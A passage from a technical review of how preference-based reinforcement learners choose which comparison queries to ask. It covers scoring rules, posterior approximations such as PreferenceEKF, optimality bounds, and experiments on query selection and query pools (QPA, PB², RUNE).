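| Query | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Entropy | Volume removal | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (identical segments) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
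| B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.203 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.029 | 0.085 |

Entropy and volume removal give A and B the same score, although A reveals nothing and B almost settles the question. They rank C below both. Disagreement and information gain rank B first and A last.

The two better rules differ on C and D. In both queries, the predictions are 0.34 apart, so the variance is the same, but C provides twice as much information. Under hypothesis 1, the teacher's answer to C is almost certain. If the teacher picks the second segment, which happens 18 per cent of the time, the probability of hypothesis 1 drops from 50 to 3 per cent. The more common answer raises it only to 60 per cent. The answer to D is fairly unpredictable under both hypotheses, so either answer leaves the learner two-thirds sure of one hypothesis.

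With β = 1, the hypotheses differ by 4.0 in their predicted reward difference for C but by only 1.4 for D. Variance is the same for a step from 0.65 to 0.99 as for a step from 0.33 to 0.67, although the first requires a much larger change in reward.

All of this assumes that the teacher's choices are as random as the learner's model implies, but most simulated teachers never err. With an errorless teacher, each hypothesis would predict the answer with certainty, so every *h*(*p*ₘ) would be zero, the information gain would equal *h*(p̄), and all four rules would rank queries in the same order. C would be useless, because the first segment is better under both hypotheses, while the answer to D would show which hypothesis is true. A learner that assumes β = 1 and uses information gain therefore ranks C and D in the wrong order when its teacher is errorless.

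Zhou and Biyik avoid this mistake by defining disagreement as the variance of the predicted labels, not of the probabilities. By this measure, C scores 0, and B and D both score 0.25. The drawback with a noisy teacher is that predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 would also score 0.25.

### Choosing many queries at once

Deep learners usually send queries in batches, because the reward model has to be refitted before the scores can change. If the learner takes the highest-scoring queries, it may choose many near-copies of one query, such as clips cut from the same fall. For example, if it asks B twice and the teacher's errors are independent, the two answers together provide 0.88 bits rather than twice the information from one answer (1.43 bits), so the second adds only 0.17. If the teacher made no errors, the second answer would add nothing.

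Scoring whole batches by their joint information gain is impractical because 140 queries have 2¹⁴⁰ possible combinations of answers, and the number of possible batches is also enormous. Batch methods therefore use approximations. The hybrid rule in *B-Pref* keeps the most uncertain candidates and then applies greedy *k*-centre selection to them, so that the final queries are both uncertain and different from one another. Unlike *k*-centre selection alone, it needs the ensemble's predictions, but it computes distances for a smaller set of candidates.

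*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) covers a method that uses determinantal point processes, which are random selections that favour variety, to choose batches of queries. In their standard form, the probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of a matrix of similarities between its members. For two queries with similarity *s*, between 0 and 1, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 1 for unrelated queries, 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and zero for exact copies. Multiplying the determinant by a score for how informative each query is makes informative queries more likely too. As with coverage, the result depends on a similarity measure that reflects what the teacher cares about.

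### Where the plausible reward functions come from

Computing either disagreement or information gain requires samples from the posterior, the distribution over reward functions given the labels. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a reward network's weights θ is proportional to their prior probability times the probability of the labels given θ. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, this distribution can be sampled directly. But a network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights, which makes accurate sampling very slow.

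Ensembles are the most common way to approximate the posterior. The learner trains several networks separately and treats each one as a sample from it. The networks may fit the labels with quite different reward functions, which is useful, but each extra sample requires training another network.

Dropout needs only one network. The learner switches off random parts of it during prediction as well as training. Each random pattern gives a slightly different prediction, which serves as a sample.

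The Laplace approximation also trains one network, then places a normal distribution around its weights. The distribution is wider in directions where changing the weights would worsen the fit to the labels less. Because a normal distribution has a single peak, this method misses any very different set of weights that fits equally well. Last-layer sampling trains the earlier layers as usual and runs an accurate but slow sampling method on only the final layer.

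### PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik propose a fifth approximation, PreferenceEKF. It relies on evidence that a large network can often be trained by changing its weights along relatively few directions. The learner finds a few hundred useful directions and keeps a normal distribution over positions along them.

1. It trains the network for 420 steps on a small starting set of eight labelled queries.
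2. It discards the first 20 steps and saves the weights at every second step after that, which gives 200 snapshots.
3. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which the snapshots vary, produces a matrix *A*. Each network now has the form θ = *Az* + θ\*, where θ\* is the final snapshot and *z* is a list of 200 numbers.
4. The belief about *z* starts as a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.07 in every direction.
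5. After each new label, an extended Kalman filter updates the mean μ and the covariance Σ.

The covariance matrix of *z* has 40,000 entries, compared with almost 29 million for all 5,377 weights. Without starting labels, the learner can use random directions instead, though it may need more of them.

A Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is *z* and the measurements are the labels. The filter assumes that a measurement depends linearly on the hidden quantity, which is false for a Bradley–Terry probability, so the extended version replaces the curve with its tangent at the current mean. Let p̂ be the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first segment, *R* the summed predicted reward of a segment and *y* the answer, 1 for the first segment and 0 for the second. With β = 1, the slope of the prediction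 and the size of the update are

$$g = \hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\nabla_z R(\sigma^1) - \nabla_z R(\sigma^2)\right), \qquad k = \frac{\Sigma g}{g^{\top}\Sigma g + v}$$

where *v*, set to 0.07, is the assumed variance of the noise in a label. The filter then updates the belief:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + k\,(y - \hat p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - k\,g^{\top}\Sigma$$

Suppose *z* is a single number with mean 0 and variance 0.07, the predicted probability is 0.5, and the reward difference grows by 4 for each unit of *z*. The slope is then 0.25 × 4 = 1, and *k* is 0.07/0.14 = 0.5. If the teacher prefers the first segment, the mean moves to 0.25, the variance halves to 0.035, and the predicted probability rises to 0.73.

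If the prediction had been 0.99 and the teacher had picked the second segment, the mean would have moved by only 0.04, because the slope is almost zero there. Such a label produces the largest corrections under the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The filter is therefore less sensitive to a single wrong label, but also slower to correct a confident mistake.

To choose a query, the learner draws 100 values of *z*, turns each into a complete network and computes the information gain from their predictions. It processes each label only once, whereas the other four methods refit to all the labels after every answer. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, a run took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for last-layer sampling.

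### How a bad approximation spoils the scores

If the networks in an ensemble are too similar, their disagreement is low even on behaviour that no label covers, so the learner never requests comparisons of that behaviour. Disagreement can also be high because training stopped early or reached a poor solution, which another label may not fix.

Overconfidence is a particular problem for information gain. If two segments are equally good, the correct prediction is 0.5, but two networks that have memorised a handful of labels might predict 0.9 and 0.1. The information gain would then be 0.53 bits, even though the teacher is equally likely to choose either segment. The subtraction meant to remove such queries works only if each network's probabilities are realistic.

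Estimating variance from a small number of samples also causes errors. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from three of them has a standard error as large as the true variance. With five samples the standard error is 71 per cent of the variance, and with 100 it is 14 per cent. Because the learner picks the highest-scoring queries from a large pool, it tends to pick ones whose scores are too high by chance.

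More samples don't help if they come from the wrong distribution. Zhou and Biyik measured held-out log-likelihood for different numbers of samples. With five samples, PreferenceEKF scored −0.22, the ensemble −0.52 and dropout −0.77, which is worse than the −0.69 a model would score by always predicting 0.5. With 100 samples, the ensemble improved to −0.31, while dropout still scored −0.72. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

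In the main comparison, on 12 simulated control tasks with 12 runs each, PreferenceEKF learned to predict labels significantly faster than ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and about as fast as last-layer sampling. It did not do significantly better with information gain than with random queries, so better queries do not explain its lead. Part of the lead existed before the first query, probably because the other methods had overfitted the eight starting labels. PreferenceEKF was also sensitive to its three noise settings, which the researchers had to tune. Agents trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method had produced the rewards, despite PreferenceEKF's more accurate posterior.

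### What an optimal rule would achieve

None of these scores comes with a proof that it needs close to the minimum number of labels. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, prove such a result for a simpler problem, which they describe using pairs of language model responses. The learner has a fixed pool of pairs and must identify the better item in every pair, with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few labels as possible.

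The analysis assumes that known features *z* describe each pair and that the teacher's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with log-odds exactly *z*ᵀθ\* for some unknown weights θ\*. It also assumes that no pair is an exact tie and that the learner may ask about the same pair repeatedly.

Zhao and Jun point out that classical experimental design wastes labels by trying to make every estimate precise, when the learner only needs the sign of *z*ᵀθ\*. Suppose the learner estimates the log-odds of one pair as 3, give or take 2, and of another as 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole interval is above zero, so the better item is already clear. The second interval includes zero, so the next label should go to that pair.

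The difficulty of a pool then depends on the quantity

$$\rho^{*} = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(z^{\top}\theta^{*})^{2}}$$

where λ divides the labels among the pairs and *H*(λ) measures how much one label reveals about the weights on average. The numerator is the variance of a pair's estimated log-odds after one label's worth of data, and the denominator is the squared size of the true log-odds. For a single pair on which the teacher picks the better item 55 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 0.2 and ρ\* is about 100. Requiring the estimate to be two standard errors from zero multiplies this by four, which gives the 400 answers mentioned earlier for the same case.

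The first of their two algorithms works in rounds. In each round, it estimates θ\*, drops the pairs whose better item is already clear, and divides the next labels among the rest. After the last round, it repeats all the queries and fits the final model to the new answers, because the confidence bounds do not hold for queries chosen in response to earlier answers. The number of labels it needs is proportional to ρ\*, apart from logarithmic factors and some further terms.

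A lower bound shows that no algorithm with the same reliability can do much better, provided that no pair is too obvious. If the log-odds never exceed 2 in absolute value, ρ\* is at most about 1.2 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. The factor rises to 19 if the log-odds can reach 5 and to about 2,750 if they can reach 10, so the result is weak for pools with very obvious pairs.

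The further terms also matter in practice. Before the main rounds, the algorithm collects labels for a first estimate of θ\*. With ten features, the formula for this step requires more than 100,000 labels, far more than most experiments with simulated teachers use.

The second algorithm is a greedy rule that avoids this step. For each pair, it subtracts the absolute value of the estimated log-odds from the half-width of the confidence interval, and it queries the pair with the largest result. Zhao and Jun have no general guarantee for this rule, but they analyse one case in which it needs far fewer labels than a rule designed only for precision. In this case there are *d* unrelated pairs. One has log-odds of ε, a small number, and the rest have log-odds of 1. The precision rule needs on the order of *d*/ε² labels, because it queries the easy pairs as often as the hard one. The greedy rule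 needs about *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the precision rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The greedy rule concentrates on close pairs, whereas information gain tends to avoid them, because their objectives differ. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ordered pair as one error, whether the items differ by 0.01 or by 10, so the closest pair takes the most labels. An agent choosing between those two items would lose almost nothing by confusing them, so most of those labels would be wasted by the measure of expected value of information.

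A deep agent also violates the assumptions, because its reward model learns its own features and its pool of segments changes as the policy improves. A guarantee about every pair in the current pool does not cover behaviour the agent discovers later. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the system trained on it.

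## Does choosing comparisons by uncertainty beat choosing at random?

In most published tests with deep agents, choosing queries by the reward model's uncertainty has worked little or no better than choosing them at random. The clearest gain was on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, while on some other tasks the selected queries gave worse results than random ones. Most of these tests measured the trained agent's true return, so it is unclear whether the selected labels produced a more accurate reward model.

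### Games and simulated robots, 2017 to 2021

In a 2017 ablation, Christiano and colleagues chose pairs at random instead of by ensemble disagreement and left the rest of the system unchanged. A simulated teacher that made no errors labelled 700 queries on each robot task, with five runs, and 5,500 on each Atari game, with three runs. On some tasks, the agent's true return was lower with disagreement than with random selection. The researchers present the comparison as learning curves and do not quantify the difference.

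The robot experiments left little room for choosing by uncertainty to beat choosing at random. A quarter of the labels, 175 out of 700, concerned an untrained policy. The networks had seen no labels before the first of those queries, so any disagreement between them came from their random starting weights. Agents with 700 labels also nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, and doubling the number of labels to 1,400 improved them only slightly. A selection rule that made each label as useful as two random ones would therefore probably have raised the final return only slightly, though the agent might have learned faster.

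A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, reported that choosing clips by ensemble disagreement did no better than sampling them uniformly and slowed the reward model's updates. They mention this in a single sentence, to explain why they sampled uniformly in their own experiments on nine games. Their results suggest why selection might fail on Atari. An agent that learned from preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and gained nothing from extra labels on Hero. These games are hard to explore, so the agent's clips probably showed little of the behaviour it needed to learn about. If more labels on such clips don't help, better-chosen ones probably won't help much either.

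In 2021, Lee and colleagues compared uniform sampling, disagreement and entropy as ways of choosing queries in PEBBLE, with ten runs each and a teacher that made no errors. The two uncertainty rules, disagreement and entropy, led to higher true returns than uniform sampling on Quadruped-walk, but not on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. Choosing queries by entropy therefore probably explains little of PEBBLE's advantage over Preference PPO on those two simpler robots.

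*B-Pref*, published the same year by largely the same researchers, repeated the Quadruped test with more rules, using budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries and ten runs per rule. It reports the interquartile mean of normalised return, the average over the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of one failed run. Disagreement and entropy again did best. Coverage-based sampling did no better than uniform sampling, and the hybrid rules, which pick a varied subset of the most uncertain pairs, did worse than uncertainty alone.

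The positive evidence for deep agents comes from one group's tests of one algorithm on one robot. The negative evidence is also weak, because returns vary so much between runs that the tests could miss a moderate effect in either direction. When Cheng and colleagues ran PEBBLE on Quadruped in 2024, returns had a standard deviation of 194 out of a maximum of 1,000. With ten runs per rule, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of 87, so a gain would have to be about twice that, or 175 points, to stand out clearly. With five runs it would have to be about 245, and with three about 320. The 2017 tasks used other reward scales, but they had only three or five runs, so some of the apparent harm from choosing by disagreement may have been chance.

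### Ties among the selected queries

*B-Pref* also found that, with the tie-giving teacher and 2,000 queries on Quadruped, selecting queries by disagreement or entropy led to more ties than the other rules but still produced higher returns. Rules that favour uncertain answers are likely to select many ties, since the model is sometimes uncertain about pairs that really are close. *B-Pref* suggests that these queries helped because uncertain pairs give the reward model a lot of information.

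Ties may explain part of the uncertainty rules' advantage. PEBBLE learned more on Quadruped from the teacher that declared ties than from the errorless one, and a rule that selects close pairs gives that teacher more opportunities to declare a tie. But ties cannot explain the whole advantage, because the uncertainty rules also beat random selection in the PEBBLE experiment, where the teacher named a winner unless the two sums were exactly equal.

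Properties other than uncertainty may also make a pair useful. In the more recent SENIOR, selecting pairs with clear and differing hand movements raised the success rate on its own. Such pairs may be easier to learn from because the reason for the teacher's preference is obvious in the clips.

### Rewards with only a few weights

When the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, the learner can track its uncertainty accurately, and the choice of rule has had a clearer effect. In 2019, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, using simulated users on four robot tasks. The learner recovered the reward faster with information gain, both in these simulations and in the accompanying user study, where people also found the information gain questions easier to answer.

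The comparison does not measure the gain over random queries because both rules select queries actively. Volume removal is also a flawed baseline, since it gives its highest score to a pair of identical segments. The user study suggests a benefit that would not appear with an errorless simulated teacher. Such a teacher judges close pairs as reliably as clear ones, so a rule gains nothing by avoiding hard questions.

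### Neural rewards with better uncertainty estimates

Zhou and Biyik (2026) applied information gain to neural reward models. They tested PreferenceEKF and the four other ways of approximating the posterior, each with selected queries and with random ones. There were 12 runs of 60 queries on each of 12 control tasks. A simulated teacher drew its answers from a Bradley–Terry model, so its errors were the kind that information gain assumes. The main measure was held-out log-likelihood, which evaluates the reward model directly.

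All five methods did at least as well with queries chosen by information gain as with random queries. Disagreement and entropy each made at least one method do worse than it did with random queries. Whether selection helped or hurt therefore depended partly on how the learner approximated its uncertainty. The benefit of information gain could be small, and for PreferenceEKF it was not statistically significant.

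The learning method mattered more than the choice of queries. Averaged over the tasks, PreferenceEKF with random queries did at least as well as the other four methods with selected queries.

Zhou and Biyik then used the reward models to train policies on fixed sets of recorded behaviour, with five runs each. The policies based on selected queries all reached similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. When all the methods are this close to the best available result, even a real difference between the reward models will hardly show in the agent's behaviour. An improvement in log-likelihood alone does not show that selection produces a better agent.

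### A contrast from language models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared selected and random queries in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without first fitting a separate reward model. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, and another model, the judge, labels pairs of them. The researchers fixed the labelling and training budgets and changed only how they chose the pairs.

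Their selection rule first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses are most unpredictable. From the pairs of responses to those prompts, it then takes those with the largest gap in implicit reward. A response's implicit reward measures how much more likely training has made it. The second step therefore favours pairs on which the model already has a strong preference, whereas selecting by disagreement or entropy favours pairs where the preferred response is uncertain.

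The table shows results for harmlessness training, averaged over three runs of each of three models with roughly one to three billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B). The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The last two columns show the change in average accuracy on standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
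|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 67% | 75% | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| DeBERTa | 84% | 97% | −9.7 | −1.1 |
| Skywork | 71% | 69% | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 70% | +0.3 | +0.9 |

Selection's lead with Beaver and DeBERTa comes mainly from cases in which some of the models trained on random pairs collapsed. For example, with Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy when trained on random pairs (standard deviation 15.9 across the three runs) and none when trained on selected pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may reduce the risk of collapse in fragile models without making training more efficient in general.

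With GPT-5-mini, random pairs gave a higher win rate than pairs chosen by uncertainty for all three models. The gap was widest for Qwen3-1.7B, at 85 per cent against 66. The standard deviations were only about one percentage point, so choosing by uncertainty clearly lowered the win rate in this case, although it preserved benchmark accuracy slightly better.

These results are weak evidence about disagreement or entropy in robot tasks, because the rule is so different. But they show that a plausible measure of informativeness can pick worse training data than random choice, and that which method does better can depend on who judges the outcome. The researchers tested only this rule, on models of up to seven billion parameters.

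### Why the gains are small

Easy tasks account for part of the pattern. The PEBBLE experiment tests this explanation most directly, because it applied the same rules to three robots and found a gain only on the hardest. Difficulty alone is not enough, though, as Ibarz and colleagues saw no gain on Atari. Selection probably helps most when the agent is short of labels, so that extra random labels would still improve the result. Extra random labels no longer helped the 2017 robots once they had 700, and never helped on Montezuma's Revenge. Rerunning Walker with 100 queries would help to separate the two explanations, because the task would be just as easy but labels would be scarce.

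Poor uncertainty estimates are another possible explanation. The 2017 method and PEBBLE both used ensembles of only three networks, and *B-Pref* recommends trying Bayesian methods instead. Zhou and Biyik provide the best test. They found that selecting by disagreement or entropy could do worse than random choice, depending on the method, which suggests that bad estimates do cause harm. But good estimates did not produce a large gain. On one walking task, with three runs, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods, meaning its predicted probabilities were closest to the observed frequencies. Yet across the 12 tasks, it gained no significant advantage from selecting its queries.

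Entropy's success on Quadruped is further evidence that a refined uncertainty estimate is not always necessary. Its tendency to select evenly matched pairs hardly matters with an errorless teacher, which labels even close pairs correctly.

Redundant batches seem a less likely cause. In the *B-Pref* experiments on Quadruped, PEBBLE sent 100 or 200 queries at a time, so a batch could easily contain near-copies, yet uncertainty sampling still came out ahead. If redundancy had been the main obstacle, the hybrid rules should have done better than uncertainty alone, but they did worse. In the PreferenceEKF experiments, the learner updated its beliefs after every answer, which removes the problem, and the gain was still small.

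However, the hybrid result is not a fair test of every kind of variety, because *B-Pref* measured the distance between two queries by joining all the states of both clips into one long vector. Two clips of the same steady walk can be far apart by this measure if one starts half a stride later. Swapping the order of the two clips in a query also changes its vector, although the question to the teacher stays the same. Some of the variety the hybrid rules added may therefore have been irrelevant to the reward.

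The teacher made no errors in the 2017 ablation or on Walker and Cheetah, so noisy labels on close pairs cannot explain the weak results there. They are more relevant to the PreferenceEKF experiments, where the teacher often picked the worse of two similar segments. Information gain, which gives less weight to pairs on which the teacher would be guessing, was the only rule in those experiments that never did worse than random choice. This is consistent with noisy labels hurting the other rules, but the experiments did not vary the noise. Running the same rules with an errorless teacher would show whether the advantage of information gain disappears.

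The remaining explanation is that random queries are already informative. Suppose the learner keeps the best tenth of its candidates. If every candidate provides between 0.4 and 0.6 bits, with an average of 0.5, selection can raise the information per label by at most 20 per cent. If a tenth of the candidates provide 0.5 bits and the others 0.02, the average is 0.068, and perfect selection makes each label about seven times as informative as random selection does. Zhao and Jun's example of one hard pair among many easy ones is an extreme case of this second kind of pool.

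Oh and colleagues favour this explanation for language models. They argue that a pretrained model already writes sensible and varied responses, so a random pair gives a good training signal. They did not test this idea by varying the pool's quality while keeping the model and the selection rule the same. In robot learning, PEBBLE's exploration phase could have a similar effect, since it fills the buffer with varied behaviour before the first query. Comparing the selection rules with and without that phase would show whether selection helps more when the pool is poor. The pool also changes as the policy improves, so a pair can be informative about the reward but involve behaviour that the agent no longer shows.

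### What selection costs

If choosing comparisons by uncertainty saves only a few labels, the savings may not cover the extra computation. For the 2017 Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 human labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A rule that saved a fifth of the labels would have saved about $7. It would save more with expert teachers, who cost more, and almost nothing with simulated labels.

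In the language-model experiments, one cycle of selecting queries and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. If people supply the labels, the extra three minutes may be minor compared with the time they spend labelling. With an automatic judge, that computing time could instead be used to label more random pairs, but experiments that give both methods the same number of labels don't test this alternative.

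## Which behaviour should the comparisons be drawn from?

A learner can only choose queries from the clips in its pool. If no clip shows a robot standing up, no selection rule can get a label for that behaviour. The 2017 method takes its candidates from the agent's latest behaviour, PEBBLE takes them from stored experience, and other methods produce clips specifically for the teacher.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the extreme case of asking all the queries at the start of training. Some of the resulting Pong agents avoided losing points but never tried to score, so they kept the rally going. This is probably because an untrained agent misses almost every ball. If it loses 70 points for each one it wins, then 70 out of every 71 early clips that contain a point show a miss. The reward model learns that missing is bad, but has almost no evidence about winning a point.

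Training then changes how often the policy reaches each state and action (its visitation distribution). An agent that has learned to return the ball spends most of its time in rallies, which the early clips hardly showed. A teacher could now indicate that scoring is better than rallying, but there are no queries left. Christiano and colleagues concluded that collecting labels throughout training improves performance and keeps the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

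### Query-policy misalignment

Off-policy methods such as PEBBLE keep querying during training, but many of the queries may show behaviour the agent no longer produces. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that this is why choosing queries by uncertainty often does little better than choosing them at random. Labels on old behaviour can improve the reward model on average while leaving it inaccurate in the states the policy now visits.

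They first showed the problem in a small navigation task. A point starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10), moving at most 1 unit along each axis per step. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal. The learner made eight queries, one at a time, about five-step segments. They ran PEBBLE with queries chosen by uniform sampling, by ensemble disagreement, or as random pairs from the most recent trajectories. Uniform sampling and disagreement mostly picked segments from places the current policy rarely visited, and the agent learned faster with recent trajectories. Uniform sampling and the recent-trajectory version both choose at random, so the difference between them comes from which trajectories they sample from.

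Hu and colleagues turned this idea into QPA (query-policy alignment), which changes PEBBLE in three ways.

1. The learner keeps a small pool of recent trajectories, ten on most tasks, and draws its queries from it at random. It needs only one reward model, because it doesn't compute disagreement.
2. Half of each training batch for the critic comes from the recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer. This hybrid replay trains the critic more often on the behaviour that the latest labels describe. It stops when the query budget runs out.
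3. The learner cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips, 35 to 45 steps long, from each labelled pair of 50-step segments and gives them the same label.

A short error bound supports the first two changes. Let ε be the reward model's average error over the current policy's visitation distribution, and α the critic's average error in estimating values under that model. A step's value is its reward plus γ times the value of the next step, under both the true reward and the model. The average gap *e* between the two values is therefore at most ε + γ*e*, which gives *e* ≤ ε/(1 − γ). Adding the critic's error gives

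$$\lVert Q^{\pi}_{r} - \hat Q^{\pi}_{\hat r}\rVert_{d^{\pi}} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where *d*<sup>π</sup> is the visitation distribution. If γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can produce a value error of up to 1. The reward model's errors in states the policy never visits do not appear in the bound. The derivation assumes that the visitation distribution is the same one step later, which is true of a long-run average. It also concerns only the value of the current policy, so it can't show whether a very different policy would be better.

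The table shows final results with an errorless teacher, averaged over five runs. The figures are returns for the first four tasks and success rates for the others.

| Task and number of queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah-run, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
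| Humanoid-stand, 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door Unlock, 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Drawer Open, 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Door Open, 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA's lead over PEBBLE is large on Walker and Cheetah, but only 5 to 7 points on the robot-arm tasks, where most standard deviations are around 40 points. Ni and colleagues found no lead for QPA in the Meta-world comparison described earlier. The evidence for QPA therefore comes mainly from locomotion tasks.

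The table can't show how much of the gain comes from the recent pool, because QPA changes other things too. On Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, Hu and colleagues added only the recent pool to PEBBLE, and performance rose clearly. But this also replaced disagreement-based query selection with random selection. A cleaner test left the rest of QPA unchanged but drew 20 or 50 per cent of the queries from the whole replay buffer, and performance on the locomotion tasks fell. Hu and colleagues argue that a learner searching the whole buffer finds high-reward behaviour only by chance. Many old clips also come from worse policies, so the teacher labels mistakes the agent no longer makes.

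A recent pool can be too small, though. Hu and colleagues tried pools of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. With 50, QPA lost its advantage on Quadruped-run. QPA did not always do better with 5 than with 10, perhaps because clips from so few trajectories look alike. On the robot-arm tasks, the team used 30 or 60. Their settings for PEBBLE list a query pool of 100, so the main results compare recent behaviour with very recent behaviour, and are weaker evidence about a pool that covers all of training.

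### What recent behaviour leaves out

By the bound in the section on reward recovery, regret is at most the sum of two errors: how much the reward model undervalues the best policy and how much it overvalues the agent's policy. Labels on recent clips correct the second error, but they correct the first only if the agent already behaves somewhat like the best policy.

An experiment in *PB²* (2025) shows how an agent can get stuck this way. In a navigation task, the first four queries led both QPA and the paper's new method to favour the upper-left region, although the highest rewards were elsewhere. After 20 queries, the new method had found a path to the high-reward region, but QPA's agent was still in the upper left. Its recent clips came mostly from there, so the teacher had little chance to prefer anything else.

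PB² trains three agents on one shared reward model. The first agent, called the anchor, maximises the predicted reward. The other two also receive a bonus for being easy to tell apart, provided that their predicted return is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's. A separate network, the discriminator, estimates the probability *q*(*i*|*s*) that agent *i* produced state *s*, and the agent's reward becomes

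$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

In a state that all three agents visit equally often, *q* is 1/3 and its logarithm is −1.10. In a state that only one agent visits, the logarithm is close to 0. With λ = 0.5, the setting for navigation, an agent therefore gains about 0.55 per step by visiting a state that the others don't. The learner then compares clips from different agents. After each update of the reward model, it suspends the bonus for a while so that the agents first adapt to the new reward.

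The table shows average returns on two small tasks, over five runs.

| Task and number of queries | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| Navigation, 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −205 |
| Navigation, 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −251 |
| Navigation, 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |
| PointMaze, 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| PointMaze, 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 58 |
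| PointMaze, 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 66 |
| PointMaze, 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 |

PB² had the highest average at six of the eight budgets, but the results varied widely. At 12 queries in PointMaze, its lead over PEBBLE was 4 points, with standard deviations of 45 and 63. QPA did worse than PEBBLE with 4, 6 or 8 navigation queries, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found in a similar task with eight queries. Results from so few labels probably depend heavily on what the first few happen to be.

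The researchers also trained a population without the diversity bonus, giving each agent its own network from a reward ensemble. Enough disagreement between the networks should have led the agents to behave differently, but the networks learned similar rewards and the agents' paths overlapped. As a result, this version performed much like QPA on the locomotion tasks. Training several agents therefore does not by itself produce a varied pool, and the result is further evidence that a small ensemble represents the learner's uncertainty poorly.

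### Exploring where the reward models disagree

RUNE broadens the pool with a single agent. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus to PEBBLE's reward wherever the three reward models disagree:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \lambda_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}, \qquad \lambda_t = 0.05\,(1-\rho)^t$$

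If the three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a step, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the bonus starts at 0.012. With the slowest decay tested, ρ = 0.00001, the weight on the bonus halves about every 69,000 steps. PEBBLE's exploration before the first query rewards any unfamiliar state, whereas RUNE sends the agent to behaviour whose reward is still uncertain, and new clips of that behaviour then enter the pool.

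On Meta-world tasks with an errorless teacher, RUNE raised PEBBLE's success rate from 64 to 80 per cent on Door Unlock with 2,500 queries, from 86 to 99 per cent on Window Close with 500, and from 80 to 100 per cent on Door Close with 500. The Door Close gain may depend on a single run, because PEBBLE's 80 per cent has a standard deviation of 40 points over five runs, which is what four complete successes and one complete failure would give. Novelty bonuses that ignored the reward models also helped PEBBLE, though less than RUNE did. In the PB² experiments, with at most 20 queries, RUNE usually did worse than PEBBLE, perhaps because the reward models' disagreement isn't informative with so few labels.

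Liang and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true reward, using steps from a random policy. On Door Open, RUNE's reward model had a lower EPIC distance from the true reward than PEBBLE's, so the broader pool improved reward recovery as well as performance. However, the misleading Mirage reward also looked accurate on random behaviour, so a low distance on random steps does not guarantee accuracy on the path to the goal.

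### Asking about imagined behaviour

A teacher can judge behaviour that the agent has never performed. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, train a network to predict the next state and show the teacher clips of predicted behaviour. Their system, MoP-RL, takes these clips from its planner. The planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each leads, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, samples new sequences near them, and repeats.

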